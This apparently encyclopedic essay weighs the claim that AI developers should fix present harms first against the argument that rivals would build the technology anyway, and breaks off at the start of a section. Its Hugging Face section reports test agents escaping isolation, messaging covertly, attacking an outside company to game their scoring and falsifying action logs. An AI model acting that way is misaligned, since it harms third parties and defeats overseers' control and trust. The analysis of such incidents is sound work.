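# Present harms of deployed AI models, and the argument that someone else would build them anyway

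## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Critics of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models regularly argue that the companies' products already harm people, and that the companies should deal with those harms before they turn to dangers that more powerful models may or may not bring. The companies often defend their work by saying that if they did not build the technology, someone else would, perhaps with less care. Both arguments are older than today's models, but they reached a wide public in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. People tend to raise them together, as if one were a reply to the other, but whether it is depends on what each argument claims.

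### What a frontier developer sells

A model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until the output is useful. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. No sharp line separates these companies from the rest, but California's SB 53 sets legal thresholds. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

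These companies mostly sell the use of the file and keep the file itself. One way to do this is through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. People who use the customer's product may not know whose model produced that answer. OpenAI (2020) launched its API with models from the GPT-3 family and described it as a general "text in, text out" service that other companies could build into their products. The study site Quizlet and the forum Reddit were among the first to try it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls the customer who builds on the API an "operator" and the person who uses the customer's product a "user".

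An app, such as ChatGPT, is a finished product that the developer provides directly to users. A model is deployed if outsiders can use it by either route, and in both cases the weights stay on computers that the developer controls.

By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can neither see what people do with it nor take it back. OpenAI later told a US government agency in a comment that it had released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the full weights once it saw no significant misuse, and had then put the much more capable GPT-3 behind an API. In 2020 it gave three reasons for using an API: it brought in money, the models were too large for most people to run anyway, and the company could respond to misuse. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the service for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns), and it reviewed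 each application before launch.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that was building an open model along the lines of GPT-3, was not convinced. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* likens the alarm over language models to security theatre, because a large corporation can easily put a model behind a commercial API and say that it has contributed to safety. The criticism has some merit, given that money came first on OpenAI's own list. Still, an API does let a company cut off customers, which makes it harder for the company to deny responsibility for what they do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

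### The present-harms-first objection

The best-known version of the objection was a response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In March of that year, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. It called for the pause to include "all key actors" and for governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. This differs from a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops without waiting for the others.

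The letter's citations included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute, writing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and that the letter addressed none of them (DAIR 2023). They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

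The reply's "none" was too strong, because the signatories also asked for safer versions of today's systems, watermarks on synthetic media (which DAIR welcomed) and liability when AI causes harm. But the reply was fair as a complaint about emphasis. The letter contains nothing about the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work went into its training, and its most memorable lines concern "nonhuman minds" that might replace us.

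On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. The March letter had made a demand of the companies, but now their chief executives were themselves warning of extinction while they went on selling the models, which made the question of their priorities more pointed. The press release called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the widely quoted statement did not mention them.

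Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) soon published a reply. They accepted that AI might one day go badly wrong, but thought most signatories believed this was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that existing harms are more urgent and that people can work on them now. They also asked why anyone should trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we will not do the hard work on the AI we have. A few weeks later, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can attend to only so many problems, so making something very unlikely a "global priority" takes attention and legislation away from things that are happening. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, so the dispute was not simply between the industry and its critics.

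Put together, and aimed at a company, this gives the present-harms-first objection:

1. The developer's products do harm now.
2. The developer answers for that harm.
3. Harm of this kind takes priority over uncertain future risk.

Therefore the developer should deal with its products' present harms before it turns to future risks.

Present harm here means harm that deployed models already cause or contribute to. Future risk means the chance of large harm, up to human extinction, from models more capable than today's. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" and "long-term", the common labels in this debate, fit these categories poorly, because discrimination by AI systems will persist for a long time and loss of control over an AI system could do serious damage within a decade.

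Whether the products do harm is a question of evidence, but the claim that the developer is responsible for that harm is partly moral and partly legal. DAIR made this claim explicitly: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The objection depends on it. Most of the 2023 critics were writing about what governments, researchers and the public should care about. Someone could agree with all of that and still think that a particular company should work on whatever it understands best and leave present harms to regulators. The company has a special reason to deal with these harms because they come from its own products.

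The claim about priority is the one that people dispute most. On a mild reading, present harm gets the larger share of money and staff, or the first call on them when there isn't enough to work on future risk as well. On a harsh reading, a developer must put present harm right before it does anything about future risk, which would probably mean never. Hardly anyone in the 2023 exchange took the harsh view. Richards and colleagues wrote that research on extinction risk should go on, and Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. The claim is supported by separate arguments about scarcity and trust. The scarcity argument has little force against a developer rich enough to work on both, but that wealth doesn't resolve the question about trust and may make it worse.

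### The replacement argument

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its staff earned start-up-like pay. Musk replied that evening that it was "[p]robably worth a conversation". By the end of the year they had helped to found OpenAI.

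Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, similarly describes its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The same reasoning now shapes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) announced the third version in February of that year. The earlier policy had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic explained the change by writing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet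 arisen.

In premises, the replacement argument runs:

1. If we do not build it, another will.
2. The outcome would then be no better, or worse.
3. An act that makes no outcome worse is not wrong.

Therefore we may build it.

Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the comparison has to use expected values. An expected value is the total obtained by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. V(build) is the expected value if this developer builds, and V(abstain) is the expected value if it does not. The argument holds only if V(abstain) is no higher than V(build).

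That could be true in two ways, which need different evidence. The two values may be about equal because a competitor would do much the same thing at much the same time, in which case a developer has to show only that it is replaceable. Or V(abstain) may be lower because the competitor would do it worse, in which case the developer has to show that it is better than whoever would replace it. Altman's email and Anthropic's documents make this second, more ambitious claim. Altman gave no reason for it beyond what the plan for a nonprofit implies. But every competitor can believe the same of itself. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sees that sprinting might drown everybody, but thinks they would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it.

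The claim that "another will" has been used to justify different actions. OpenAI's founders started a laboratory on much the same premise, and EleutherAI used it to justify giving away the kind of model that OpenAI had decided to keep behind an API. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. The group argued that well-funded actors would build one whatever anyone else did, so volunteers might as well release a model and let safety researchers study it.

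None of these texts includes the moral premise that an act is not wrong if it makes no outcome worse. The companies go straight from a forecast about competitors to a decision, but that forecast cannot by itself establish what anyone may do. Someone who thinks an act can be wrong even if others would have done it can accept every prediction in Altman's email and still reject the conclusion.

### Three questions in one dispute

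Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone in this debate into two camps, one focused on present harms and one on extinction, since the supposed camps back many of the same policies. They do find a difference over how much developers can do. People who stress present harms tend to think that developers have a great deal of control over the effects of AI and should answer for them. People who stress extinction more often think the future depends partly on geopolitics and competition, which no single company controls. The objection and the replacement argument conflict over much the same question, since the objection assumes that a developer's choices matter and the replacement argument relies on their mattering much less than one would suppose.

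Even so, the two sides are often arguing about different things. However a company came to exist, once it has products and customers it must decide which harms to deal with first, and so where its money, staff and attention go. When critics complain about synthetic media or the treatment of data workers and a company replies that a rival would be less careful, the company has changed the subject to who should build the models.

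Critics change the subject too. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the signatories of the extinction statement really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That is a good challenge, but it concerns whether to build at all, which a person can answer either way without ranking present harms against future ones. On this question the pause letter's signatories were close to its fiercest critics, because both denied that someone was bound to build larger systems. The signatories pointed out that society had held back from other technologies, such as human cloning. DAIR called the race to build larger systems a set of decisions driven by profit and "not a preordained path".

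Altman's email was about who should build AI, a question that comes up only for someone who already believes that somebody will. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest recent answer from a company. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build, and that a careful developer can make the total risk lower than it would be if that developer did not exist. Amodei also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so who builds has some effect on how soon everyone faces the question of whether to build. He now wants the industry to slow down, though not to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the AI future is inevitable and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That dispute is about who decides, and being the most careful builder does not by itself give a company a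 special claim to decide.

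## What harm deployed AI models do now and who answers for it

The present-harms-first objection starts from two claims, that a company's products do harm now and that the company is responsible for that harm. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, though its quality is very uneven. The second is hard to judge without knowing who could have prevented the harm, and when a model reaches people through an API, several parties might have been able to.

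### Who handles a request

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on a frontier developer's API. A manager at another company uploads 300 CVs and asks for the best twenty. The tool adds its own instructions and sends the CVs to the developer's computers, where a model ranks them. The model marks one applicant down because of her name. She receives a rejection and never learns that a model read her CV.

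| Party | Can foresee | Can detect | Can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | That the model may favour some groups, because it can test for this before release | Very little, because each request looks like office work | Retrain the model, forbid the use, close the account |
| API customer (the software firm) | The same, for its own product and with realistic CVs | Lopsided rankings across all its clients, if it keeps records | Strip names from CVs, change the instructions, withdraw the tool |
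| User (the employer) | That a ranking may be unfair, if anyone has warned it | Lopsided results among its own applicants | Read the CVs itself |
| Injured third party (the applicant) | Nothing | Almost nothing, because one rejection looks like another | Complain or sue afterwards |

This discrimination can happen without anyone intending harm. It shows up only when someone compares many applicants, and a rejected applicant, who has the most reason to do that, sees only their own rejection letter.

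In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models more than 500 publicly available CVs and varied the names on them. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%. The study simulated hiring with open-weight models, so it is evidence of the bias a carelessly built hiring tool would show, but it doesn't measure how many employers use one.

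Courts have started to consider whether companies that supply hiring software can be held liable, as well as the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by the software company Workday and got none of them, sued Workday. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. Workday is closer to the software firm in the example than to the developer, and nobody has yet tested whether the argument extends to companies further removed from the employer, such as the developer.

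The developer knows the most about the model, though it knows the least about the applicant. By retraining the model, it can change every product built on it at once, whereas the software firm can protect only its own clients' applicants. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for defects in the model, and the software firm responsible for using it on people's livelihoods without checking it. Blaming one doesn't excuse the other. The objection requires only that the developer be responsible for part of the harm.

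### Suicide, delusion and dependence

ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app, so no API customer stands between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

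Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, put the number of weekly users that month at more than 800 million. For the first group this gives:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

That is roughly how many people talk to ChatGPT while they may be at risk of suicide. It measures exposure, so it includes many people who would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, some who may have gone to it because they had nobody else to talk to, and some who presumably came away better for it.

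The estimate is uncertain even as a measure of exposure. OpenAI explains in a footnote that to catch a useful share of such rare conversations, it has to accept some false alarms, much as a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with its estimate, and the system must also miss some people who are at risk.

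On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found the updated GPT-5 model compliant with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people a week, which gives 108,000, is therefore not a sound estimate of how many get a bad answer. A bad answer also doesn't necessarily cause an injury.

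I would put more weight on another of OpenAI's numbers. The company estimated that the update cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide. If that is right, many of the earlier bad answers were avoidable, and OpenAI was the one that could have prevented them.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied ChatGPT caused his death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things, and pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also said that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used the chatbot.

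That last point bears on causation, and a court has to take it seriously. The terms of service are a weak defence, since a person in crisis is very unlikely to comply with them. A month before its reply, OpenAI had itself published the estimate that leads to 1.2 million people a week. That doesn't settle what the company knew when Raine was using ChatGPT, but it makes it much harder to argue in later cases that such harm was unforeseeable.

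OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifiers, programs that score text for danger, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI had the technical means to flag the conversation but alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, the failure lay in how OpenAI had decided to respond to warnings, rather than in its classifiers.

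Some of the people who get hurt took no part in the conversation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the two cases continue at the same time. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling addressed overlap between the suits and did not decide who was at fault.

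By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, and eight US states had sued it over harm to young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has established the states' allegations. The states also raise a concern about future risk, demanding that OpenAI stop developing models capable of improving themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

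### Sexual images of real people

Causation is much easier to establish when the model's output is itself the harm. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside Musk's social network, X, so one owner controlled the model, the app and the place where its images appeared. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the start of the flood of images to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. People then used Grok to undress real women and children in photographs.

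The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images.

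The Center estimated that Grok generated 23,000 sexualized images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Working backwards, that implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, which turns an estimate into a minimum. The true number may well be higher, but the sample doesn't show that.

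The 3 million figure counts sexualized images whether or not the person shown consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, and did not determine who had consented. Musk's bikini picture would presumably count as sexualized, and one woman may appear in hundreds of images. Consent is irrelevant for the images of children. Even if the estimates are several times too high, this is present harm on a very large scale.

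The company could also stop it. X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added further blocks over the following days, although the separate Grok app reportedly still let users undress people in pictures. The company could easily detect the pictures because they were appearing in public on its own network. The users who typed the requests are also to blame, but it is hard to think of a case where a developer has less excuse.

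Regulators first investigated the platform, X. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and then opened a formal investigation. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk to people in the UK and how quickly it removed illegal images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month under the EU's law on online platforms.

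On 2 December 2026 the EU also began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban covers services built for this purpose, services that lack sufficient protection against it, and people who deliberately use AI this way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. European law thus holds developers, users and the companies that connect them responsible for different parts of the harm.

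Enforcement appears to lag behind the law. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce those it has, and on this evidence enforcement looks more urgent.

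### Cyberattack and fraud

People who use AI for crime intend harm and hide it, and the developer sees only part of what is going on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps built to defraud their users. These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and the company says they aren't typical.

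Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search their code for passwords and keys, and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. The cardholders had no connection with Claude and no way of knowing it had been used in the theft.

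These cases also don't fit the simple chain in the table. In one case, the attackers stole AI API keys, the passwords that identify a customer to the developer, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so the customer in the developer's records was itself a victim. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated people.

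Refusing malicious requests and closing accounts prevent some misuse, but not all of it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but Anthropic found that its safeguards did worse when the operator split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces across many sessions. One banned operator was back within days. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban had no effect on the platform, which ran on other models on local machines.

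It is harder to say how much of the damage Claude caused. Anthropic calls the extra harm someone does with AI "uplift", and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. It argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have taken many skilled people. Anthropic can read the logs, so its judgement is informed, and I find it plausible. But nobody ran the same attacks without Claude for comparison, and criminals were searching the internet for weak points long before they had AI.

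When criminals use a model to cause harm, the developer is responsible for its precautions. It would be unreasonable to blame Anthropic for every theft in which a criminal used Claude, or to excuse it just because a criminal was involved. Anthropic knows that people will try to misuse Claude, only it can watch for the same trick across all its accounts, and it earns money from the access.

### The Hugging Face break-in

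In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case doesn't fit the definition of present harm neatly, because the agents were running in an internal test and one of the two models they used was not public. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, with no API customer or outside user involved, and the injured third party was another company.

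The test measured whether agents could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and the outside world. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

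Two of the investigators work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third was a contractor there. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program, and less to steal the answers. The agents went ahead even though they had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some also worked out how to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind.

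Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and there was so much text that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. I doubt that any of this affects the main finding that hundreds of agents took part in an attack nobody had asked for, which matters more than whether the exact number was 700.

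Agents that escape their confinement, work together and tamper with the evidence had been a standard example of future risk, but in this case they did present, though limited, harm. According to KQED, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. The third party saw more than the developer did, unlike in the hiring example, where it can see almost nothing.

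California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs of earlier escapes, and notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

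Under this argument, a company's warnings about future risk count as evidence that it could foresee a present harm. That seems fair to me, since a company that warns of a danger and then fails to guard against it can hardly claim to be surprised. An awkward side effect is that, if courts accept the argument, a developer that warns early and in public will be easier to sue than one that keeps quiet.

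The state claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. It wants court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The servers that the agents left were OpenAI's, though the other laboratories may well have the same problem. No court has ruled yet. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

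### What incident counts leave out

Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The bigger difficulty is that the figure comes without a total number of test runs. Eighty losses of control in a thousand runs would be alarming in a different way from eighty in ten million, and a single experiment in July involved tens of thousands of agents.

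Anthropic has likewise published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These figures don't show what share of all accounts were misused. The count also depends on how hard the company looks. If Anthropic doubled its investigations team, bans would probably rise even if the amount of crime stayed the same, and a developer that never looked could report zero.

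Counts of lawsuits are an even worse measure of harm, because a suit records only an allegation. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* includes the case of a man who says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her and then dropped the case for lack of evidence.

A denominator would give a rate, and that still wouldn't tell us how much harm the model added. For that one needs to know what would have happened without it. If N people use a model in some risky situation, p₁ is the share who come to harm with it, and p₀ is the share who would have come to harm anyway, then:

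added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀)

OpenAI's figures give only an estimate of N, about 1.2 million people a week. If talking to ChatGPT raised the chance of a suicide attempt in this group by one in 10,000, there would be 120 more attempts every week. The published figures would be the same if it lowered the chance by that amount and there were 120 fewer. The same information is missing for Grok, but it matters less because the images are themselves an injury, even if some users would otherwise have gone to an undressing website.

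A developer could get closer to an answer by releasing a safer version to a random half of its users first and comparing what happens to the two groups. Withholding a safer model from people at risk raises obvious objections, and tracking users' health raises privacy problems. OpenAI compared the models' answers instead, which is easier but much less informative.

A developer can be responsible for a particular injury even if none of this is known. A medicine can help most patients and still kill a few through a defect its maker should have caught, and the families of the dead have a claim regardless of the medicine's average effect. Similarly, if a court finds that ChatGPT contributed to someone's death, evidence that it kept others alive would not rebut the parents' claim.

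## Whether a developer should deal with present harms first

The third premise of the present-harms-first objection is that present harm takes priority over uncertain future risk. This premise is hard to test as stated, because people who accept it can still want a company to do very different things.

### What "first" could mean

The strictest version of the view that developers should deal with present harms first gives those harms absolute priority. Hardly anyone held this version in 2023, and it is very hard to defend, because a developer would have to choose removing one more insulting reply over preventing a future disaster.

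"First" could also mean that the company fixes present harms before it starts on later ones. That order makes sense if the later ones can wait. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) measures urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. A harm that hasn't happened yet can therefore be urgent if there is little time left to prevent it. The report recommends a rapid response for some risks and long-term monitoring, safeguards before deployment or routine management for others, rather than ranking all risks in a single order.

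A third possibility is to let the developer research whatever it likes but not release its next model until certain present harms fall below a set level. The company loses time and revenue, but nobody has to rank present harm against future risk. Companies already set such conditions on release for themselves, and they can drop them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI decided to stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. The company said it would address that risk in other ways, but the risk could no longer hold up a launch.

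Finally, present harm could get the larger share of the safety budget. Outsiders could check this fairly easily if companies published the figures, but they would learn little from it, because some of the most useful work is cheap, and a company could spend 90% of its safety budget on present harms without doing it. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, gives an example in a New York Times essay republished as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adler says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

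### Evidence, measurement and trust

We can know that Grok undressed people in photographs without relying on a theory. The arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe have more steps, and critics have found weak ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI agents will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but points out that the argument also requires many agents to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Usefulness alone doesn't establish this, since money also helps people with many goals and most of them wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

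Thorstad adds that language models understand what people mean better than the simple systems in the standard examples. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, and that stronger ones are needed given the amount of policy interest.

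The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents identified the attack as outside their task and still carried it out, so a model's ability to give the right answer is weak evidence of what it will do. But the attack was mainly aimed at getting a test's scoring method, which is far from an attempt to rule anyone. Thorstad's criticism also leaves the size of the danger open, because a lack of proof that AI is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe.

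The evidence for present harm is firmer, but the evidence for any given remedy may not be. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations measure exposure, not added harm, so a program to help the people in those conversations could still do very little.

A company that deals with present harms first can at least find out whether its work succeeds. Adler argues that mental health harms are visible and measurable, while dangers such as AI systems deceiving humans are not, and that some models already recognise tests and hide what they can do. A company that can measure results can drop what fails, which is a considerable advantage over several years. But if it funds only what it can measure, it will neglect the harms it can't, and it also chooses the measurements. Adler complains that OpenAI published rates of suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users without earlier figures, so nobody outside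 the company could tell whether the rates had fallen.

Adler's main argument is that if companies want the public to trust them with technologies that could reshape civilization, they must first show that they can manage today's simpler risks. The same executives decide whether to hold back a launch over either kind of risk, so a company that skips a $10 test has given some indication of what it will do when a test takes three months. The engineering does differ, and a company could be good at keeping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager but bad at keeping thousands of agents inside a test environment, or the reverse. Adler's argument is still a good one for a release condition, but it has little bearing on how to divide a budget.

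### Two programs compared

The usual argument for putting future risk first is based on expected value. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two programs that cost the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

The first program finds and fixes faults in a deployed model, and has a 90% chance of preventing 1,000 serious injuries this year:

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 expected injuries prevented

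The second lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would injure 10 million people just as seriously. If it lowers that chance by d, it prevents d × 10,000,000 expected injuries, which is more than 900 when:

d > 900 / 10,000,000 = 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000

Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99% would be enough.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), on the safety of particle colliders, argues that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one is also averse to risk. This is a reply to people who think it is a mistake to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar point about an earlier collider. A one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people comes to 120 expected deaths, and the paper argues that nobody would have allowed the collider to run if it were certain to kill 120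 people.

This reasoning works well for someone deciding whether to create a risk, but it is less compelling for someone choosing what to fund. Suppose the second program has a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of cutting the risk by a full percentage point. Its expected effect is 10 in 100,000, slightly more than the first program's, although the money would almost certainly be wasted. Someone who mainly fears terrible outcomes may accept that, but someone who wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody will choose the first program, which isn't obviously irrational.

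### Identifiable and disadvantaged victims

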